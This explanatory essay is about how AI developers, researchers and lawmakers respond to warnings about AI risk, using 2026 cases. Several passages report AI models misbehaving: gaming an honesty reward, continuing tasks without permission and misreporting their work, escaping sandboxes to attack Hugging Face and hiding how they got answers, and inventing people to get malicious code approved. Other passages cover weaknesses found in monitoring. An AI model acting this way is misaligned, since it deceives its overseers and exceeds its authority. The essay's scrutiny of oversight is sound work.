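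The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem lasted only a few days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

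OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its human testers. Like the engineers at Thiokol, the testers could not put their judgement into numbers, while those who favoured the launch had figures to support them.

However, the testers' warning looks stronger in hindsight than it was. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they often do, their unease about this one was weak evidence. Even weak evidence may have been enough to justify a delay, because the company had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year and could probably have postponed this one with little harm. If a bad launch harms OpenAI ten times as much as a short delay, a delay is worthwhile once the chance of a problem exceeds about 9 percent.

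OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also added tests that should catch sycophancy if it returns, but testers may again notice the next fault before anyone can measure it.

### What speaking up can cost

An employee who thinks the company is making a mistake can go public, but may be penalised even if the warning is right. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The promise lasted for life, and the terms forbade them to reveal that it existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

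When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing put at risk equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. The threat may have discouraged criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out, so silence from former employees before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had no concerns.

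In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

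Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They evidently thought that even asking for the right to warn carried some risk.

More researchers left in 2026, for various reasons. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes two resignations in February. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate users. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to ensure an organisation's values guided its actions. By August several senior people had also left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) gives no reasons for these departures, so they are not evidence that the company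 ignored anyone's warning.

On 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

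Coxon gave up money by leaving when he did, which is good evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that Anthropic had ignored a particular danger. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would under pressure to race. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, staff may overestimate how much they would lose by pausing, and so want stronger evidence before acting on a warning.

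Employees can sometimes speak up without leaving. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Doing so would have been riskier under terms like those OpenAI used before May 2024.

### Pauses before and after harm

Developers sometimes act on warnings even when no attack has made headlines. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy.

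By April, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of those in use. Around the same time, it said it would not release Mythos to the public because of the model's hacking ability, according to Gizmodo.

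OpenAI's clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent enough for difficult work and keeping it within its instructions. The company gave up the planned launch before customers had used the model. The later GPT-6.2 Astra still left known obstacles out of some reports.

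Other pauses followed known incidents:

| Measure | When in 2026 | Reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training | February | Signs of cheating | Before known harm |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments | April | Faulty environments | Before known harm |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public | April | Hacking ability | Before release |
| OpenAI halts some research use of its models | July | Attack on Hugging Face | After harm |
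| OpenAI restricts work on GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Before known harm by Astra, but after the attack |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | By 18 August | The attack and Astra's test results | After harm |
| Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests and some reinforcement learning | By 31 August | Break-ins during tests | After harm |
| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training for 11 days | From 20 September | Escape from a sandbox | After the escape |
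| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Results of internal tests | Before release |

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July dated back to April, the month of its freeze. The company was fixing its training environments without knowing that its models had already started to do harm elsewhere.

Most of the early measures dealt with faults that would also have hurt the developer's own product. A model that cheats in training is worse at real work, and customers will not want an agent that misreports what it did. The company bears much of the loss from such faults, so it has good reason to act on weak evidence. The decision to withhold Mythos is a stronger sign of restraint, because a hacking tool would mostly harm outsiders.

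Anthropic's account of its work in February and April also appeared only on 31 August, when it had an interest in showing that it had been careful. To support the account, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that Anthropic had found to reward or allow cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's public models did. This is good evidence that faulty environments are worth removing, but it probably overstates the effect of neglect alone, because the researchers deliberately concentrated the bad environments.

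During OpenAI's September pause, teams of agents that the company had told to attack its research systems found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed training on 1 October.

It is harder to judge how much the summer's delays improved GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI put it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol through simulated tests designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding systems when a task was too hard. Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. But Mint reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. Astra may have learned to avoid attacks in situations like those OpenAI tested without becoming more restrained in general.

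Warnings that developers heed are probably undercounted, because a problem fixed in time rarely becomes news. The public learned of Anthropic's February decision six months later, and only because the company chose to describe it.

### Alarm as advertising

Pausing has commercial benefits too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. According to AP, some sceptics see companies' warnings about their own products as a way to make those products seem all-powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, so they had a reason to impress investors.

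This explanation best fits warnings about hacking ability, since a security company could also read such a warning as a recommendation. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported one in December 2025, before the models' release. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the more serious "Critical" level for Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, at first limiting its most advanced hacking skills to a group of testers.

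But the rating also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which requires safeguards for a "Critical" model while it is still in development. Many of its projects involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August. The advertising theory fits GPT-6.1 Astra even less well, because a company gains little by telling customers that its next product goes beyond its instructions and misreports its work. Publicity also can't explain why Anthropic kept quiet for months about the training it had discarded.

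A company that wants attention may still be right about the danger. Outsiders can test a company's warning. The AI Security Institute did this with Mythos Preview and confirmed that the model could take over a simulated company network. It is much harder for outsiders to check a developer's claim that its models are safe enough to continue. In mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some of those models' riskier training for several weeks.

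## Why researchers dismiss alarms, and why some deserve it

Researchers, like companies, have something to lose by raising an alarm. They depend on colleagues who review their papers, funders who decide whether their work continues, and a reputation for sound judgement. Colleagues may remember one mistaken warning for years, but few will blame a researcher for missing a danger that everyone else missed.

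Suppose a researcher loses 10 points of reputation for a false alarm, gains 20 for a correct one, and loses 1 if she and everyone else stay silent about a real danger. If the danger has a probability p of being real, she gains 20p − 10(1 − p) points on average by speaking up and loses p by staying silent. Speaking up is better for her career only if p is above about 32 percent. A hundred researchers could each see a 25 percent chance of a serious problem, and none of them would have a selfish reason to mention it.

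Researchers have the opposite incentive when they publish, because a paper about a model that suddenly gained an ability is easier to publish and publicise than one in which nothing unusual happened. Suppose 20 teams independently look for a surprising ability that a model does not have, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the model has it. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one team will make this mistake, and the others may never publish. A researcher who keeps quiet about a vague worry at work may therefore still overstate a clear-looking result in a paper.

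### The smoke-filled room

People may also overlook a danger because nobody around them seems worried. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors whom the experimenters had told to ignore it.

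The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real participants. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups. If each member had been as likely to report it as a person who was alone, about 98 percent of groups would have done so. The samples were small, and the 10 percent figure represents one person out of ten, but the differences are too large for chance to explain.

The students who stayed told the experimenters they had not thought it was a fire. *Beyond Fire Alarms* (Grace, 2021) quotes some of their explanations, including steam, air-conditioning vapour and a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Taking reassurance from two calm companions was somewhat reasonable, but in the groups of three nobody knew what was happening, and each person's outward calm reassured the others. A team of AI researchers looking at a strange result can also settle on a harmless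 explanation, such as a faulty grader, because nobody on the team looks alarmed.

### Whether AI can have a fire alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used the experiment to explain why people put off dealing with the risks of advanced AI. He argued that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He thought people stay in a smoky room mainly because they fear embarrassment, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about whether there is a fire.

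Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky predicted that saying AGI was close would remain socially risky until AGI existed, because people could argue about every earlier sign. For instance, a computer's 1997 win over the world chess champion showed partly that AI had improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought.

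Yudkowsky expected even leading experts to miss the approach of AGI. He cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away and flew two years later. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who was 90 percent sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky chose cases in which the experts were wrong, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that the prediction feels the same to the person making it whether it is right or wrong.

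Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, replied that alarms do not work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some diners had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms help mostly because they wake people who are asleep, or because someone in authority has already decided that everyone must leave.

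She also doubts that fear of looking scared explains the original result. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though the others could not see how they reacted.

According to Grace, concern usually builds in steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and somebody gets up to look. In 1975, geneticists held a conference on the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, after a few of them had raised concerns and gradually persuaded others. The reputation example shows how this could happen. Once one researcher has spoken, the next has less to lose by speaking, but also less credit to gain. If a false alarm now loses a researcher 3 points and a correct one earns 10, the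 threshold for speaking falls from 32 to about 21 percent. Researchers who put the danger at 25 percent would therefore speak only after someone else had.

### What happened after the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 is a partial test of the two views. It was the kind of dramatic public event that might have produced agreement about the risks of AI, although it did not show that AGI was near.

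People disagreed about whether the Hugging Face attack was cause for alarm. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, described the reaction in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. When he posted on the social network Bluesky about agents leaving notes on how to escape, he received many hostile replies. Some called the attack a marketing stunt, and others said that software without intentions was nothing to worry about or that the agents were only imitating stories in their training data. In the same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Sam Altman was in Washington pushing for a fast rollout of OpenAI's latest model. Three months later, Higgins (2026) still described the alarm as panic in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*.

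But many people acted without waiting for agreement. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that, in the week of OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries. By September OpenAI was calling the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for slower development. After Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning, two Anthropic employees publicly backed him, as Grace would expect once somebody else had gone first.

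Yudkowsky was right that even a striking event would leave people arguing, but Grace's account better describes what they did next. Whether concern is embarrassing also seems to depend on the audience, since a post that drew abuse on Bluesky would have been unremarkable among people who work on AI safety. But most of this action came after the harm. Step-by-step escalation was fast enough for an attack that Hugging Face could contain within days, but it might be too slow when the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky.

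### Two views of early signs

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, believes that people will see dangerous abilities coming. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her brother to lie about where she was hiding, but whispered so loudly that Ng heard every word. He expects AI to learn to deceive as gradually as children do, so that people will catch clumsy attempts long before skilful ones appear. In support, he cites Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that many seemingly sudden gains come from the choice of metric. His confidence also depends on developers continuing to red-team and monitor their models.

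The agents' rule-breaking grew more serious over the course of training in the months before the July attack, which partly supports Ng. But OpenAI measured that trend only afterwards, and gradual change gives a warning only if somebody is measuring it. Deception, unlike arithmetic, also becomes harder to observe as a model gets better at it, just as Ng's daughter would have been harder to catch once she had learned to whisper.

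Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect warning signs too but doubt that anyone will know what to do with them. In the book's online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they compare AI companies to OceanGate, which took tourists to the Titanic wreck. OceanGate fitted its submersible's carbon-fibre hull with sensors to detect weakening. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. OceanGate made several more dives before the hull imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board.

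Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the readings did not help because nobody had a theory of which ones were dangerous. AI researchers likewise have no theory of how a model's drives will change as it becomes more capable, so an optimist can always explain away a bad sign. In controlled experiments, for example, researchers can sometimes get a model to try to kill its operators. The model may be acting as an AI in a story, or it may be pursuing a strategy, and researchers cannot tell which. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers who dismiss such signs might be right most of the time, but think one mistake could be fatal.

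Their example also shows that people can act sensibly without a complete theory. Lochridge had none, but he refused to authorise crewed tests until somebody had scanned the hull for flaws. Some AI developers have also stopped work over signs they did not fully understand, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training in February 2026. The argument for needing a theory is stronger when developers have to decide whether a repair has worked. Without a theory of why GPT-6 Astra behaved well in OpenAI's simulated tests but not in the AI Security Institute's, OpenAI cannot say which result better predicts what the model will do elsewhere.

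### The argument over "rogue" agents

Some critics think the July attack was serious but "rogue agents" is the wrong name for it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the company neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the attack. She thinks describing the models as autonomous suits OpenAI because it makes them look powerful and absolves the company. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour instead of management's decisions may build OpenAI's defence for it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked and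 simply cheated.

There is good evidence of ordinary failures, such as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and its decision to resume testing in early July. Willison (2026) finds the lack of oversight easier to understand because companies test models at such a large scale, and OpenAI may have been running dozens of benchmarks at once.

Khlaaf's claim that basic practices could have "perfectly prevented" the attack is harder to support, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards over the summer and another agent still escaped in September. Other organisations have had similar trouble. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes an agent that escaped its limits during a test by the AI Security Institute, tried to put malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. Poor containment explains how agents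 reach the outside world, but not why they try to do such things once they get there.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the July attack an early example of AI that has "gone rogue" because the agents reached another company's network without any human knowing or approving. It adds that the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers. The term is accurate in that sense, but to many readers it suggests rebellion or malice, and the investigators found that the agents were trying to get a good score. It is clearer to say that the agents went far beyond their task and that OpenAI failed to notice. Newton argues that both facts matter, because a company can be responsible for a model it does not fully control.

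A few critics have gone further than the evidence allows. METR found that the agents broke into another company's systems and tried to disguise how they had got their answers. Higgins writes that later reporting showed the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but were poorly restricted and had followed a logical path to an outside server. Better restrictions might have stopped them, but they still hacked and cheated.

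### GPT-2 and LaMDA

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, makes a different criticism in Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*. He sees OpenAI's account of the July attack as part of a publicity campaign that began with GPT-2 in 2019. In his view, the company calls its technology dangerous to suggest that it is powerful and worth investing in. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI did not invent it. But Thickstun objects to how the company presents such events, and GPT-2 is a reasonable case for examining that objection.

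In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Many researchers mocked the decision. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that new humans could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies.

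OpenAI had samples showing that GPT-2 could write several fluent paragraphs on many subjects, though some had taken several attempts. It had no evidence that anyone would use the model to do harm. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had already built and published a copy using about $50,000 of computing. A survey by Cornell researchers found that people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 they gave a version half its size.

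The fear about this model therefore turned out to be exaggerated. But OpenAI had presented the staged release as an experiment, and it had few drawbacks beyond a nine-month wait for the full model. The company looked for evidence of harm during the delay and changed its decision when it found little. Publicity may have been one of its motives, but those who ridiculed the company did not address whether a short delay was worthwhile.

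The second alarm came from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing whether the company's conversational model LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. In June 2022 he told the *Washington Post* he believed LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have feelings and experiences. Google put him on leave and dismissed him in July. The company said its ethicists and technical experts had reviewed his claim and found a lot of evidence against it.

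Lemoine's main evidence was a transcript, edited together from several conversations, in which LaMDA's answers described emotions and a fear of being switched off. But early in the conversation he had told the model he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. A model trained to continue text would probably have produced such answers whether or not it felt anything. Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, illustrated this by asking GPT-3 what it was like to be a squirrel, which it answered just as fluently.

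The *Post* reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine explained that she had not treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. He may have been right, but the same explanation applies to his own conversations with LaMDA. The model's answers can't be evidence if a "yes" is taken to show sentience and a "no" is taken to show only politeness. Google had good reason to reject Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient on this evidence, although that does not settle whether some future AI could be.

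### Saying beforehand what would count

Doubters can make the same mistake as Lemoine. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recounts that the French Academy of Sciences once denied that meteorites existed, arguing that there were "no stones in the sky". It was reasonable to doubt strange reports that nobody could explain, but the flat denial gave witnesses no idea what evidence to bring. Doubters who say in advance which result would change their minds give other people something to look for, and make it harder for themselves to explain that result away later.

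Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One cited Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems were then getting 50 to 60 percent of them right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 percent in two years.

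A few months later, a system may have reached about 70 percent. The forecast seems to have held for its two years, although models reached about 90 percent in 2019. It was still a good answer because anyone could check it. Experts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI, so a sceptic who makes such a forecast may well be wrong, but would learn something from the mistake.

Grace recommends choosing a personal trigger for action in advance, so that people notice if they later make excuses. Ng could say, for example, that he would change his mind if an ability to deceive went undetected through years of competent testing and then caused serious harm. The July attack would be weak evidence against his view by that standard, because OpenAI's monitoring was poor. People who called the attack a marketing stunt could have asked for confirmation from outside OpenAI, which Hugging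 Face and METR have since provided.

The person raising the alarm should accept the same test. Suppose two engineers at the bookkeeping company disagree about whether the three invented receipt numbers in 200 tasks show that the new version of the model is worse. Before running another 2,000 tasks, they agree to treat the problem as real if at least 20 contain an invented number. At the old rate of one in 200, they would expect about 10, and the chance of seeing at least 20 would be below 1 percent. If the new version invents numbers in three tasks out of 200, that chance would be about 98 percent. If they find 24 cases, the doubter should help fix the model, and if they find 11, her colleague should withdraw the claim that it has got worse.

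## Rules meant to make warnings harder to ignore

The two engineers can keep their agreement about the 20 cases because neither has much to lose by it. This may be much harder for a manager with a launch date, so developers and lawmakers have tried to decide in advance what must happen after a warning. Some rules require a specific action after a certain test result or make stopping the default. Others involve outsiders or require a company to report to the state.

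### Thresholds set in advance

A developer that sets a threshold in advance decides what to do about a bad result before it has a model it wants to sell. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each one required. The company promised to pause training if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI also requires safeguards for models whose abilities reach its "High" or "Critical" levels.

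The wording of such a rule matters as much as its threshold. Suppose the bookkeeping company decides not to release an agent that invents receipt numbers in more than 1 percent of tasks with missing receipts. The new version did so in three of 200 tasks, or 1.5 percent, but that result is reasonably compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent. So the release manager can argue that nobody has shown the rate to be above 1 percent.

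If the rule instead requires evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the new version clearly fails. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 tests without an invented number. This stricter rule would also hold back some acceptable products, because an agent with a true rate of 0.2 percent would invent at least one number in 300 tests about 45 percent of the time. OpenAI applied the stricter kind of reasoning in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a "Critical" hacking ability.

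A developer can also change the rule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. The company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the highest levels.

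The argument about competitors may be correct, since a pause by one company does little good if another soon builds the same thing. It also reflects the effect described earlier, in which a developer tolerates a higher probability of harm when a rival gains. But a promise to pause is most useful when a competitor is close behind, because managers are then most tempted to continue. Anthropic's argument about unclear tests is a weaker reason for dropping the promise. A policy can treat an unclear result as a crossed threshold, as the stricter bookkeeping rule does, though the company would then pause needlessly more often.

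Anthropic's freeze on training environments in April and its pauses in August came after it had dropped the pledge, so the company could evidently stop without it. But those decisions depended on its managers' judgement at the time, which the pledge was meant to constrain.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports, in which Anthropic explains why it considers its models safe enough. METR has reviewed parts of the February and August reports. Outside reviewers can expose a bad argument, but their findings do not oblige Anthropic to stop.

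### Stopping as the default

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff confirmed that agents were using an unauthorised message board but let the test continue. The company's new rule for alerts is meant to prevent such decisions. OpenAI says its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are paged at any hour for the most serious alerts, and anyone paged can end the experiment. If they cannot prove within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

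The rule therefore allows about an hour between detection and a pause, and leaves the burden of proof with anyone who wants to continue.

The rule leads to more needless pauses, and how many more depends mostly on how many false alarms reach the staff. In the earlier example of ten million runs, a monitor with an independent second check raised about 1,000 false alerts and 90 real ones. If staff can clear four out of five false alerts within half an hour, they will pause 200 harmless runs along with the 90 bad ones. At four hours per needless pause, the company loses 800 hours of work. With the first monitor alone, there would be about 100,000 false alerts, 20,000 needless pauses and 80,000 lost hours, and few companies would keep to the rule for long.

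Staff may also start calling alerts false too readily, to avoid a pause that would annoy their colleagues. A second team could detect this by rechecking a random sample of the alerts that staff closed within the half hour.

OpenAI plans two additions that would leave less to the judgement of the person on duty. It is building a system that automatically shuts down a test if nobody responds to the alert. It is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must always escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. With such a list, the responders on 27 June would have had to escalate what they found even if they thought it harmless.

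There is little evidence yet of how well the rule works. On 20 September the run continued well past the half hour. Counting later pauses, and how many of them were needless, would show whether staff now follow the rule and how much it disrupts runs.

The rule also doesn't cover misbehaviour that raises no alert. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found new weaknesses.

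### Six days at OpenAI

An outside investigator can catch a mistake that everyone inside a company shares, and the public has more reason to believe an outsider's findings. How much an investigator can find depends on the terms of access, and METR published its terms with its account of the Hugging Face attack.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which ended before the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

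The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents were thinking and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had requested the question about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

METR had published a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it agreed to these terms. The plan, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, would let investigators run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth and received unredacted transcripts, most of which seemed to have small gaps. But they could not run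 the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, and they had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

The two extra visits made a large difference. On the first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These were a poor guide to what the other agents on the message board were doing. The investigators described the problem in their drafts, and OpenAI eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they showed signs of the break-in.

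OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore tell where something important is missing, but they cannot evaluate the missing material.

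METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It acknowledges that it still had a conflict of interest because it depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in the future. They write that this concern affected their decisions while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

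The admission makes the report more credible because METR didn't have to make it. But readers still cannot know which passages would otherwise have been harsher. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The agents' habit of using message boards developed during training, weeks before the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose so early. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company while it trains and uses its models. Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would have such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

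Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The choice of Accenture has drawn criticism. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose from an unfavourable report than METR does, though it may still do careful work.

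OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
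- Transluce will spend six weeks on site assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

It is less clear how much of this work has started. Apollo gave no start date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The access is also narrower than what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he spoke of "employee-like access". Under the agreement with Apollo, OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal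 Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These restrictions matter because it was often particular people who knew about the earlier warnings. An internal team saw the message board in May, and two employees e-mailed executives about monitoring. An evaluator who can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved might never meet the next person with such a concern.

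Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI controls too much of the assessment for it to be independent. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

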